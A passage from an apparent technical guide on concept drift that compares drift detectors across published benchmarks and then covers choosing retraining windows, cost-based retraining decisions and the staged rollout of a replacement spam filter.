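| EWMA | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD did best overall, DDM was in the middle or lower, and Page-Hinkley and EWMA were near the bottom. ABCD(X) was almost perfect on permuted features and useless on swapped labels, as expected, since it does not use labels.

Most of these scores are poor in absolute terms. The window for an abrupt drift covers about 5.5% of a stream on average, so about 5.5% of alarms from the timer that ignores the data would be correct. If the timer goes off often enough to hit every window, its F1 is about 0.10. On swapped labels, DDM, RDDM and Page-Hinkley scored no higher than this. SEED scored clearly higher but still missed 42% of the swaps.

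Some of the misses may be harmless. Filtering out high values of a feature causes only virtual drift, which may not raise the error rate. A detector that monitors errors would then be right not to raise an alarm, but the scoring counts this as a miss.

Gradual drifts were harder for most detectors. RDDM and GMA (geometric moving average) caught nearly all of them, but only 7–8% of their alarms were correct. The timer's share of correct alarms is about 11%, because the window for a gradual drift is twice as long as for an abrupt one. On gradually swapped labels, 23% of alarms from SEED and STEPD were correct. In a side test on synthetic streams, however, gradual drifts were not harder. On the SEA stream, SEED's F1 was 0.46 for abrupt drift and 0.63 for gradual drift, and ADWIN's was 0.04 and 0.54.

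Tuning improved the median F1 of most detectors, and Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of STEPD's success to it. SEED did about as well with its default settings, so it is the safer choice for a team with no data to tune on.

They conclude that Page-Hinkley and EWMA have fundamental limitations, but Page-Hinkley's scores may be partly due to the settings they searched. They tried no threshold below 30, although 6.8 was enough for the spam filter. They also varied a fading factor, which in common implementations shrinks the running sum at every step. Half of the values they tried were 0.9 or lower. At those values the sum can never exceed 10, so it could not reach any of their thresholds and trigger an alarm.

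Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that they used one classifier for the main results, assumed that labels arrive immediately, and shuffled the examples, which removed all dependence between neighbouring ones. In service, errors often cluster, so false alarms may be more frequent than in this test. The tree also kept learning, which makes drift harder to detect than with a frozen filter.

### The classifier changes the detector's score

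A detector that monitors errors measures drift only through the classifier that makes them. Iovine and colleagues show how much this matters by running the same detectors on the same gradually drifting stream, called SINE, with three different classifiers. They used a common combined score:

score = (mean examples between false alarms / mean delay) × share of drifts detected

The adaptive tree in the table is a Hoeffding tree that replaces branches when they become inaccurate.

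| Classifier | Examples between DDM's false alarms | DDM's mean delay | Drifts DDM missed | DDM's score | CUSUM's score | ADWIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 | 40.4 | 8.8 |
| Adaptive tree | 23,130 | 358 | 80% | 14.4 | 22.9 | 7.2 |

DDM ranked first with naive Bayes, even though it missed most of the drifts, because it raised so few false alarms. It ranked last with the Hoeffding tree, perhaps partly because of repeated alarms. A tree that keeps outdated branches can go on making extra errors long after a drift, and older scoring rules may count each later alarm as false.

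The results of Cerqueira and colleagues, who tried five classifiers on electricity prices with swapped labels, show the same effect. Page-Hinkley's F1 was between 0 and 0.06 with four classifiers and 0.78 with the fifth, a boosted ensemble called OzaBoost. ADWIN's F1 ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely preserved across classifiers. That is true of SEED, whose F1 never fell below 0.50, but not of Page-Hinkley.

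Iovine and colleagues propose giving every detector the same simple classifier to monitor. This classifier, the Sliding Heatmap, divides the input space into a grid and counts the labels of the last W examples in each cell. It predicts the most common label in the new example's cell. If that cell is empty, it uses the adjacent cells, and if those are empty too, it picks a label at random using a fixed seed. After an abrupt drift, W new examples replace all the old ones in its counts, so Iovine and colleagues also use W as the length of the detection window.

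They replace the old score, which is undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, with one that always lies between 0 and 1:

M1 = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of counted alarms that are false) × (1 − delay / window length)

The four alarms in the earlier example give an M1 of 1 × 1/3 × 0.94 = 0.31. A single score hides differences that matter to an operator. A detector that finds every drift at once but raises nine false alarms for each has an M1 of 0.1, and so does one that finds one drift in ten at once and never raises a false alarm. The first would suit a team that can check alarms with little effort, but the second misses nine drifts in ten, which almost no team could accept.

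With this arrangement, Iovine and colleagues tested 10 detectors at default settings on 16 real and synthetic datasets, averaging over nine versions of the Sliding Heatmap. ADWIN detected the most drifts. Page-Hinkley and DDM were slow to detect drifts but raised few false alarms, while SEED, RDDM and ADWIN raised more. SEED's results varied least between versions of the heatmap. Gradual drifts were again harder to detect, and no detector was best on every measure.

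The remedy makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but an operator can't use it to predict how a detector will perform with a different classifier. Unlike a frozen filter, the heatmap discards the old concept within W examples. The heatmap suits data with few features. With 20 features split into two intervals each, the grid has about a million cells, so most would be empty unless the inputs cluster tightly.

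### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Tests at default settings partly compare the thresholds that the detectors' designers chose. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tried to remove this effect. He ran each detector on 10 versions of each of four kinds of synthetic stream, all 20,000 examples long: one with no drift, one with pure virtual drift and two with real drift. At default settings, EDDM raised a false alarm in every run, DDM in 65% of runs, ADWIN in 18% and Page-Hinkley in 13%.

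Oda then tuned each detector, aiming for no false alarms on separate stable streams. No setting he tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley avoided false alarms only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in the SEA streams. ADWIN, once tuned, missed 60% of those drifts. D3, which monitors inputs, raised no false alarms but missed every real drift.

DDM raised many false alarms in Oda's test but performed well in Iovine and colleagues'. The classifier may again explain the difference, since Oda's detectors monitored a logistic model that kept learning.

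Oda's own detector uses labels. It trains one classifier to tell old examples from recent ones by their inputs, and another to do so from the inputs and labels together. If the second classifier does better, p(y|x) has changed. The detector found every drift within 500 to 1,650 examples, with no false alarms in 40 runs. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, it detected real drift exactly that much later. The evidence is limited, because Oda designed the winning method and ran few trials. He estimates that the true share of runs with a false alarm could still be about 9%.

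### EDDM and its relatives

Cerqueira and colleagues list EDDM among their detectors but give no results for it, and Iovine and colleagues did not test it. The most recent comparison to favour EDDM is by Khan and Sadaoui, who tested 15 methods at default settings on six synthetic and two real streams. They scored each method by the AUROC of the classifier it controlled instead of by its alarms. These are the averages for the Hoeffding tree.

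| Method | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| EWMA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| FHDDM | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| RDDM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| FTDD | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

FHDDM applies Hoeffding's inequality to a sliding window of recent results. FTDD replaces STEPD's test of proportions with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when errors are few. Khan and Sadaoui conclude that EWMA and EDDM were the most reliable of this group.

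The results give little reason to choose EDDM. Its lead on gradual drift is 0.02, and on two of the three gradual streams every method in the table scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about as good as guessing. An ensemble called Adaptive Random Forest scored 0.96 or more on the same two streams, so those streams were learnable. The results on real streams may also contain a copying error, because all 20 figures for these five methods are repeated in the same order for five others, including ADWIN.

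In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to the case of a frozen filter. They trained each of five classifiers once, then checked later batches of data for drift without retraining. The data came from 10 versions of each of three synthetic streams. On abrupt drift, ADWIN raised its alarm in the right batch every time, with no false alarms. DDM and EDDM missed every drift, whichever classifier they monitored.

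The test of false alarms was much weaker, because only the first two batches of each stream came before the drift. The electricity price data had about as few batches before its known change on 2 May 1997, when a wider wholesale market opened, because testing began in mid-April. DDM flagged every drift-free week with two of the five classifiers and none with the other three. EDDM flagged every drift-free week with all five.

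Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also report that false alarms became common when gradual drifts lasted 10,000 examples or more. This is odd, because an alarm raised before a drift starts can't depend on how long the drift will last. The software that generated the streams normally centres the transition on the chosen drift point. If it did so here, the "drift-free" batches already contained examples of the new concept, and some of those alarms were correct.

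*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found almost the opposite for EDDM. It tested nine detectors on 2,760 synthetic streams with a Hoeffding tree. The last column comes from separate streams without drift.

| Detector | Drifts detected | Precision | Mean delay | False alarms per stream without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 95% | 0.00% | 15 | 62,914 |
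| STEPD | 96% | 0.01% | 516 | 4,628 |
| HDDM | 77% | 1.65% | 1,271 | 42 |
| Page-Hinkley | 72% | 5.18% | 1,867 | 12 |
| ADWIN | 35% | 7.40% | 2,192 | 4 |
| DDM | 5% | 1.82% | 2,168 | 3 |

As in the test by Frías Blanco and colleagues, EDDM's delay was short because it raised alarms almost constantly. Its false-alarm count is higher than its designers' description of the method allows. EDDM needs 30 errors before each alarm, so it can raise at most 3,333 alarms in 100,000 examples, the length of the streams that the paper plots. The program may have counted one alarm many times or failed to restart the detector.

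The paper also defines the monitored value as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, the reverse of the coding DDM and EDDM are designed for. If the program followed that definition, both were testing for improvements in accuracy, which might explain why DDM detected only 5% of drifts. This would not affect ADWIN, which reacts to changes in either direction. Drifts in a small region are harder to find. ADWIN detected 22% of drifts that changed part of one class and 43% of those that changed several classes completely.

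STEPD raised thousands of false alarms in the 2023 test but placed second in Cerqueira and colleagues' test, where tuning could lengthen its window from the usual 30 results to as many as 1,000. An operator who installs STEPD without tuning it should expect results closer to those of the 2023 test.

### Why one test found EDDM slowest

*McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, the 2017 paper that introduced the MDDM detectors, reports that EDDM was the slowest detector it tested. On the SINE1 stream, the classes swapped every 20,000 examples, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came within 250 examples of a swap. With a Hoeffding tree, EDDM detected an average of 0.22 of the four drifts, raised 34 false alarms and had a mean delay of 244 examples.

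The mean is so close to the limit that the paper probably counted each missed drift as a delay of 250. If so, the 3.78 missed drifts account for 945 of the total delay of 975, and the 0.22 that EDDM detected account for the other 30, or about 138 examples per detected drift. The 2023 comparison left missed drifts out of the mean, and EDDM missed very few drifts there, so its mean delay was 15.

EDDM's misses fit the way it works. The tree's error rate was about 13% before a swap and would jump to about 87% after it. Even with a change that large, EDDM would need roughly 950 examples to detect it after a stable period of 20,000, and the window closed long before that.

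EDDM's few detections could also be luck. A timer that went off 34 times in 100,000 examples would hit an average of about 0.3 of the four windows, slightly more than EDDM did. On LED, a stream with gradual drift, EDDM did better than a timer with a window of 1,000 examples, but it still found an average of only 0.66 of the three drifts.

### Matching a detector to the job

Because the classifier affects the results so much, a team should test candidate detectors on its own classifier. It can take a few months of the filter's stored results, in their original order, from a period without known drift, and tune every detector to the same low false alarm rate. It can then inject the kinds of drift it is worried about, for example by swapping the labels of the newsletters, and compare how quickly each detector responds and how many drifts it misses.

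The benchmarks can suggest which detectors to include. In the table, "strong" evidence means a proof or consistent results from independent tests, "moderate" means support from one large test or partial agreement among several tests, and "weak" means that the tests conflict or even the best detectors did badly.

| Drift | Labels | Cost of a false alarm | Candidates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
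| Abrupt, with a clear rise in errors | Prompt | Low: an alarm starts a check | SEED; STEPD if tuned | Moderate: they led the test by Cerqueira and colleagues, and SEED was fast and stable in the test by Iovine and colleagues |
| Abrupt, with a clear rise in errors | Prompt | High: an alarm replaces the model | CUSUM or Page-Hinkley with a simulated threshold; ADWIN with a small δ | Strong in theory for CUSUM with known error rates; weak in benchmarks, where rankings conflict |
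| Gradual | Prompt | Low | SEED; STEPD if tuned | Weak: they led, but only about a quarter of their alarms on swapped labels were correct |
| Gradual | Prompt | High | No detector alone; confirm each alarm with new labels | Moderate: most alarms were false for every detector that monitored errors |
| Any real drift | Late or few | Any | The same detectors, run on a random audit | Strong that label delay adds directly to detection delay; weak on which detector is best |
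| Large change in the inputs | None | Low | ABCD(X), D3 or BNDM | Moderate: ABCD(X) scored 0.98 on permuted features, but D3 missed three of five drifts in real insect data |
| Change in p(y\|x) only | None | Any | None; collect some labels | Strong: a proof rules out detection, and D3 and ABCD(X) failed on such drifts |

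## Training the replacement model: which data to keep

An earlier alarm leaves less new data for training the replacement. DDM raises an alarm 104 messages after the newsletter drift, when its warning store holds about 55 messages. The EWMA chart raises one after about 20 messages.

For the spam filter, 55 messages are enough because it has only one number to learn, the cut-off. A cut-off fitted to them would be about 0.02 from the true 0.75 on average, and the new filter would misclassify about 11.5% of messages. Most classifiers have much more to learn. Suppose the filter instead sorts mail into 100 equally common kinds, 25 of them newsletters, and gives each kind its most frequent label. After 55 messages, more than half of the kinds have not appeared, so the filter has to guess their labels. It would misclassify 36% of messages, more than the outdated filter's 30%.

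The team could add older messages, which are plentiful. Three quarters of them still follow the current rule, but the old newsletters carry the wrong label. A filter trained on all the messages will keep mislabeling newsletters until the new messages outnumber the old. That takes as many messages as the filter had handled before the drift, whether that was 1,000 or 100,000.

### The best window under steady drift

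When the concept keeps moving at a constant speed, the team can calculate how far back to go. Training on the last n messages causes two kinds of extra error. Sampling error comes from having few examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Staleness comes from the age of the examples and grows in proportion to n:

extra error = c/√n + αn

Here c depends on how much the model has to learn, and α on the speed of the drift. The sum is lowest where its derivative is zero:

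−c/(2n^(3/2)) + α = 0, so n = (c/(2α))^(2/3)

The best window is therefore proportional to α^(−2/3), the same relation as for ADWIN's window under steady change.

Suppose the true cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.75 over 25,000 messages, or 0.00001 per message. A filter trained on the last n messages lags by about n/2 messages, and each 0.01 of lag in the cut-off adds 0.8 percentage points of error, so α is 0.000004. With c = 1, or 10 percentage points of sampling error at 100 messages, the best window is 125,000^(2/3) = 2,500 messages.

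| Window | Sampling error | Staleness | Total extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 4.0 points | 0.25 points | 4.25 points |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |

A training window four times too long or too short adds only one or two points of error, so a rough estimate of the drift's speed is enough to choose the window. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be 10,000 messages and the extra error would be 1.5 points.

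Proofs in learning theory support this calculation. If the distribution changes by at most Δ per example, and the set of possible classifiers has VC dimension ν (a measure of its flexibility), the best window gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee a better order. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises these older results.

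Those results assume that someone knows Δ, which is rarely true. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need Δ. It starts from the newest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares each candidate classifier's performance on the last r examples with its performance on the last 2r. If the largest difference exceeds what chance could explain, it stops and keeps only the last r examples. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

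However, the constant factor is large. With both of its constants set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm would keep old messages in the window until about 65,000 new ones had arrived after the newsletter drift. A team would do better to try a few window lengths on past data and keep the one that best predicted the following weeks.

Weighting messages by a fading factor works much like using an unweighted window. A factor of 0.9992 gives the training data the same average age as a window of 2,500 messages and averages out about as much noise.

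### Starting again after an abrupt change

Neither kind of window suits an abrupt change. With a 2,500-message window, the new newsletters outnumber the old ones only after about 1,250 messages. It is better to discard the old data, as DDM does, but the timing still has to be chosen. For a filter that handles 100 kinds of mail, the table compares a full reset with relearning only the 25 newsletter kinds. The outdated filter has a 30% error rate.

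| New messages | Full reset | Relearning only the newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 36% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 15% |
| 200 | 20% | 13% |
| 500 | 12% | 10.5% |

A full reset becomes worthwhile after about 95 messages. If training takes few resources, the team can install a first replacement soon after that and retrain it as messages accumulate. If each installation takes many resources, the team should wait longer, but keeping the outdated filter from message 100 to message 500 causes about 50 more errors than retraining as messages accumulate.

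Nobody can calculate this break-even point in advance for a real model. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, retrained time-series forecasting models on 128, 512 or 2,048 examples after each alarm. The best size varied widely. For one type of neural network, 512 examples worked best on readings from a simulated chemical plant and worst on recordings of human movement.

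Their own method, CALIPER, chooses the size from the data. It predicts each new reading from earlier ones several times, giving similar past situations a different weight each time. It starts retraining once enough similar situations have accumulated and stronger weighting does not make the predictions worse. CALIPER came close to the best fixed size on all four datasets. The method relies on each reading depending on the one before, so it would not work for a stream of unrelated messages.

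A simpler replacement model needs fewer examples. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that retrained only on labelled examples from after the estimated start of the drift. On a stream of airline delays with artificially corrupted inputs, this left 1,890 to 2,289 examples for each retraining instead of 2,700. The corruption did not change the correct answers, so leaving out the older examples did not help. With the same data and windows, a naive Bayes classifier was right 58.3% of the time and a Hoeffding tree 54.3%. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the tree's lower accuracy to its handling of the flight number, which had 6,585 different values. On this stream, the choice of learner mattered more than any retraining policy they tested.

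### Keeping all the data

Keeping all data is the best choice after a false alarm or when only the mix of inputs has changed, since the old labels are still correct. It can also work when drift is mild. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared keeping all data with using a sliding window on three tasks: predicting disk failures at the storage company Backblaze, and predicting failed computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. The two methods had the same AUROC on the Backblaze data, and the window was one point better on the Alibaba data. On the Google data, which covered only 29 days, the full history was up to 1.5 points better. On a fixed schedule, retraining with the window used almost 25% less energy than retraining on the full history.

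This comparison is a limited test of keeping old data, because the window held half of each dataset and the full history was at most twice as long. A team with ten years of records could see a much larger difference in both energy and accuracy.

Discarding too much data can also reduce accuracy. In Dasari's tests on loan records, retraining the continuously learning model from scratch at regular intervals lowered its post-drift accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Dasari attributes the drop to the small buffer of recent data used for each full retrain, which made the model briefly lose what it had learned before. The difference is small, but it means the full retrains were a waste of money.

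### Replacing only the part that failed

Relearning only the newsletters did much better than a full reset in the earlier table, but it requires knowing which kinds of mail have changed. Some models detect this automatically. A Hoeffding tree runs each example through a series of feature tests to a leaf, which holds the predicted label. The tree replaces a leaf with a new test only when the best feature beats the second best by a margin unlikely to arise by chance.

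Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, put a change detector at every node of such a tree. Their Hoeffding Window Tree, and the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree built on the same idea, then work as follows:

1. When the detector at a node signals a change, start growing an alternate subtree there.
2. Send each new example that reaches the node to both the old subtree and the alternate one.
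3. When the alternate becomes more accurate, swap it in.

If the newsletters change, only the branch that handles newsletters has to regrow, and the old branch stays in use until the new one is better. This suits drift that affects a limited region of the inputs. If the change affects all the inputs, the whole tree has to regrow.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove a guarantee for a variant that also starts an alternate tree at the root. After an abrupt drift, with high probability, the variant's error is no higher than the outdated tree's and approaches that of a new tree started some time after the drift. If the error rate rises by 0.2 after 10,000 stable messages and δ = 0.002, the guaranteed wait before that start is about 3,400 messages, far longer than the usual delay of ADWIN, the tree's drift detector.

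An ensemble of models that vote can replace its members one at a time. Adaptive Random Forest replaces the trees that have drifted. Dynamic Weighted Majority instead changes the weight of each member's vote. The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (SEA) trains a new member on each chunk of data and drops the least accurate one. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble also trains on chunks but weights each vote by the member's accuracy. These methods suit gradual drift because the ensemble can contain some members trained on the old concept and others trained on the new one while both concepts coexist.

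### How long recovery takes

An ensemble that learns in chunks can recover from drift only as fast as the chunks arrive. In *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021) ran an Accuracy Weighted Ensemble with different chunk sizes on a stream with one abrupt drift. It needed about the same number of updates to recover whatever the chunk size, so it needed more examples when the chunks were larger. Before the drift, however, the ensembles with larger chunks were more accurate and more stable.

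One approach is to train ensemble members on large chunks of data in stable periods and small ones after a drift alarm. The chunk size drops to 30 examples after the alarm, then grows by 10% per chunk until it reaches its normal size or accuracy stabilises. Training ten new members would usually take 10,000 examples at a normal chunk size of 1,000, but takes about 460 with the smaller chunks.

Kozal and colleagues measured recovery as the number of examples needed for accuracy to reach a set share of its later peak, such as 80%. Small chunks roughly halved this number for abrupt drifts. The saving is smaller than the reduction in chunk size would imply, probably because ensemble members trained on 30 to 60 examples are weak. The gain largely disappeared for gradual and incremental drifts, where accuracy never drops sharply and the chunks often returned to full size too early.

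The 80% mark is also lenient. If the spam filter's accuracy peaks at 90%, it counts as recovered at 72%, barely above the outdated filter's 70%. An operator should measure recovery as the number of examples until the error rate is within a point or two of its old level, and count the extra errors made in the meantime.

### Fine-tuning a large model

A few hundred new examples are too few to train a large neural network from scratch, so teams usually adjust an existing one. The method that takes the least computation freezes the network and trains only a new last layer. In the theory of the best window, the error bound and the best window both grow with the cube root of the flexibility ν, so a last layer with a thousandth of the full network's flexibility has a tenth of the error bound and needs a window a tenth as long. This works only if the frozen part still extracts useful features. If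 a network already recognises newsletters, a few labels are enough to teach it that readers want them, but a frozen network may extract nothing useful from a new kind of malware.

Regol and colleagues used this design on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs, with a linear layer on top of a pretrained vision model. They did not compare it with retraining the whole network, so their results do not show how much accuracy the design loses.

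Continuing to train all of the old network's parameters can produce large errors after an abrupt change. In tests by Fujiwara and colleagues, a small neural network updated this way had a mean squared error of 412.6 on the movement data, compared with about 7 for one retrained on new data after each alarm. The differences were smaller for a Transformer, and continued updating did best on one of the four datasets. Dasari's linear models did well with continued updating, so whether it works depends on the model.

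### Bringing back an old model

If an earlier concept returns, the team may already have a suitable model. Suppose it has kept the spam filter with the 0.5 cut-off alongside the current one with 0.75, and readers stop wanting newsletters again. The two filters disagree on 25% of the mail, and when they do, the label matches the right filter's prediction with probability 0.9. About 20 labelled messages should include five disagreements, which are enough to pick the right filter 99% of the time. The filter with 100 kinds of mail would need hundreds of messages to relearn the old labels.

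The team should also compare the stored models with a newly trained one, because a concept that looks like an earlier one may differ from it. A related system, Matchmaker, matches each incoming example to the batches of training data that suit it.

Neither Dasari nor Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that could reuse a model trained on an earlier concept, so the weak results on recurring drift in both studies are not evidence against reusing old models.

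### When a retrain pays for its cost

Retraining is worthwhile if it prevents more damage than it causes:

(old error rate − new error rate) × examples until the next drift > cost of retraining, in errors

If the filter with 100 kinds of mail retrains on 500 messages, its error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.12. If the concept then lasts for 10,000 more messages, retraining prevents about (0.30 − 0.12) × 10,000 = 1,800 errors. Retraining is worthwhile if it costs less than misfiling 1,800 messages. It is never worthwhile if the labels have only become noisier.

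Sadeghian and colleagues tested a version of this rule on 13 streams, eight real and five made by altering real ones. At each alarm, the policy multiplied the accuracy lost by the average number of examples between alarms so far, or by 2,700 if the average was lower, and retrained if the product covered the cost. It assumed that retraining would recover all of the lost accuracy, which is optimistic.

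The best policy depended heavily on the cost of a retrain relative to an error. When a retrain cost as much as one error, retraining every 2,700 examples had the best average rank of the six policies without the cost rule, and never retraining had the second worst. When a retrain cost as much as 200 errors, constant retraining ranked second worst, but the differences between policies were small enough to be due to chance. The cost rule beat the researchers' own more cautious system on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain cost 10 errors or fewer. At 1,000 errors, it did better on seven streams and worse on five.

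The rule's failures came largely from its estimate of how long the benefit of retraining would last. When alarms are frequent, that estimate is only 2,700 examples, so if one retrain is counted as equal to 1,000 errors, the rule allows retraining only after accuracy has fallen by 37 points. On two streams it almost stopped retraining, and accuracy fell to 42.5% and 25.4%. On the airline data, with a retrain counted as equal to one error, the rule delayed one retrain by 210 examples. The outdated model then set off so many more alarms that the policy retrained more often than one without the rule.

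Regol and colleagues forecast the benefit instead. They fit a simple regression to the records of a few past models to predict how accurate each present and future model will be in each coming period. The system then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using the 95th percentile of each as a cautious estimate. The table gives results on the electricity prices, with the cost of a retrain set to 0.9 or 0.1 times that of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

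| Policy | Retrains, high cost | Total cost, high cost | Retrains, low cost | Total cost, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN alarm (5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The forecast had the lowest average cost across a range of retraining costs on six of seven datasets. Its lead was large on the wildlife photographs (3.05 against 3.74 for the next best), though that test had only three trials. On some other datasets the lead was negligible. The method needs several past models and a fairly regular pattern of decline, so it suits gradual decline better than sudden changes such as the newsletter drift.

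Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. With T periods, a retraining cost of a (in the same units as above), and models from consecutive periods that differ by at most L in error rate, the best schedule has at most T − √(a/L) retrains. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 messages a month, a retrain costs as much as 2,000 misfiled messages, and the error rates of consecutive months' models differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Then a is 0.2 and L is 0.002, so the limit over 12 months is 12 − √100 = 2 retrains. The limit is loose here, because even a single retrain could save at most about 840 misfiled messages, fewer than the 2,000 it costs.

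A team with a fixed training budget must also decide how quickly to spend it after each drift. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* that spending at full speed at the start of each concept and then stopping is optimal only if a concept's expected remaining life shrinks with its age. A holiday spam campaign meets this condition because it will end soon after the holiday. A change in taste may not, because one that has already lasted a year will probably continue for much longer than one that began yesterday. In that case, it can be better to hold back part of the budget until the change has proved durable. The proof assumes that data from the new concept are available at once, so a team short of labels may have to delay training in either case.

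Training time can also limit the number of updates. Dasari's simulations allowed only one retrain at a time. When a retrain was due every 500 examples but 520 arrived while each new model was being trained and installed, the system skipped every second retrain. This halved the number of updates without warning the operator.

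## Putting the replacement into service

A new filter should not take over just because an alarm went off and training has finished. The alarm may have been false, the fault may lie outside the filter, and a model trained on a few dozen messages can be worse than the one it replaces. A careful team takes these steps:

1. Check that the data feed and the labels are sound.
2. Limit the damage while the new model is in training.
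3. Run the new model, called the candidate, on the same incoming messages as the old one, without acting on its verdicts.
4. Compare the two, and switch only if the candidate is clearly better.
5. Move the mail across in stages.
6. Keep the old model ready to return.
7. Restart the drift detector with a baseline measured on the new model.

The feed check comes first because the later steps can miss a broken feed. Suppose a software update halves every score. The old filter, with its cut-off at 0.5, now delivers every message and misclassifies 50% of them. A candidate trained on the halved scores would set its cut-off at 0.25, misclassify 10% and beat the old filter in any comparison. Once engineers repaired the feed, the candidate would junk every message scoring above 0.25 and misclassify 30%, while the old filter would misclassify 10% again. Retraining is right only if the change in the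 feed is permanent.

### Limiting the damage in the meantime

The table compares four ways of handling mail after the newsletter drift, assuming that staff correctly judge every message they read. All figures are shares of the total mail.

| Stopgap | Spam delivered | Wanted mail in junk | Mail that staff read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the outdated filter | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Deliver everything | 30% | 0% | 0% |
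| Staff check the junk folder | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Staff check only scores from 0.5 to 0.75 | 5% | 2.5% | 25% |

Delivering every message is the simplest rule, and it makes exactly as many errors as the outdated filter. But it does less harm if losing a wanted message is worse than seeing a spam message. If it is three times as bad, the outdated filter does 80 units of harm per 100 messages and delivering everything does 30.

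The option in the last row limits which messages the filter decides, so it requires knowing where the filter fails. Checking 40 messages from the junk folder would be enough to find out. About 20 would score below 0.75, and about 18 of those would be errors, compared with about two of the other 20. The common alternative of sending people the cases in which the model is least confident would not work here, because this filter is equally confident in every verdict.

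A team can simply switch some classifiers off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. A bank that switched off its fraud screen would let more fraud through, so it would do better to replace it with a crude rule, such as holding all payments above a fixed amount for review.

### Comparing the two models

The test messages must be newer than the candidate's training data, since a model that memorised its training messages would score perfectly on them. Suppose staff label 100 such messages, and the old filter gets 30 wrong and the candidate 12. Both get the same nine messages wrong, so those nine don't help show which model is better. The models disagree on 24 messages, and the candidate is right on 21 of them.

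The sign test asks how easily chance could produce such a split. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. There are 1, 24, 276 and 2,024 ways for the old filter to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 24 tosses. Doubling the total to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives

p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024) / 2^24 ≈ 0.0003

The team should switch.

Now suppose the old filter makes 15 errors and the candidate 12, with 8 made only by the old filter and 5 only by the candidate. The same calculation gives p ≈ 0.58, so the data don't establish which is better. The candidate could plausibly be 10 points better or 4 points worse. If the true rates match the sample, the team would need about 145 disagreements, or 1,100 messages, for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. Until then, it should normally keep the old filter, because switching takes work and carries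 risks.

The team can run both models on everything and label only the messages where they disagree, rather than all 1,100, because the sign test uses only the disagreements. The random audit is still necessary, because the disagreements alone do not give either model's error rate.

Staff who recalculate p after every label and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05 will switch too often by chance. The betting method described earlier avoids this. The team starts with one unit of play money, multiplies it by 1.8 whenever the candidate wins a disagreement and by 0.2 whenever the old filter does, and switches if the total reaches 20. After the newsletter drift, a good candidate wins nine disagreements in ten, and the total reaches 20 after about nine disagreements, or 36 messages. With either method, ten copies of one newsletter should count once.

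The comparison also protects against false alarms. If the filter that sorts 100 kinds of mail is retrained on 55 messages when nothing has changed, the candidate misclassifies 36% of messages and the old filter 10%. The old filter would be right in about 29 of 32 disagreements. If the only change is noisier labels, a well-trained candidate will rarely disagree with the old filter, so the team can see that switching would gain nothing.

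### Switching in stages

Some faults appear only when the new filter's classifications take effect. For instance, the software may put messages in the wrong folder or respond too slowly under full load. Teams therefore often start by sending the new filter a random share of the traffic.

The right size for that share depends on how fast the labels arrive. Suppose the team needs 60 labelled results to judge the new filter and labels every message the filter handles.

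| First stage | Label delay | Messages the new filter handles before the team can judge it | Extra errors by the old filter meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of mail | None | 60 | 228 |
| 50% of mail | None | 60 | 12 |
| 5% of mail | 5,000 messages | 310 | 1,178 |
| 50% of mail | 5,000 messages | 2,560 | 512 |

When labels arrive promptly, a small first stage offers no protection, because a faulty new filter handles 60 messages either way. The smaller stage also keeps the outdated filter in use for longer. When labels arrive late, a small stage exposes far fewer messages to a possible fault, but the old filter makes more than twice as many extra errors during the wait. The small stage is therefore worthwhile if a fault would be much worse than the drift, as it might be in a hospital.

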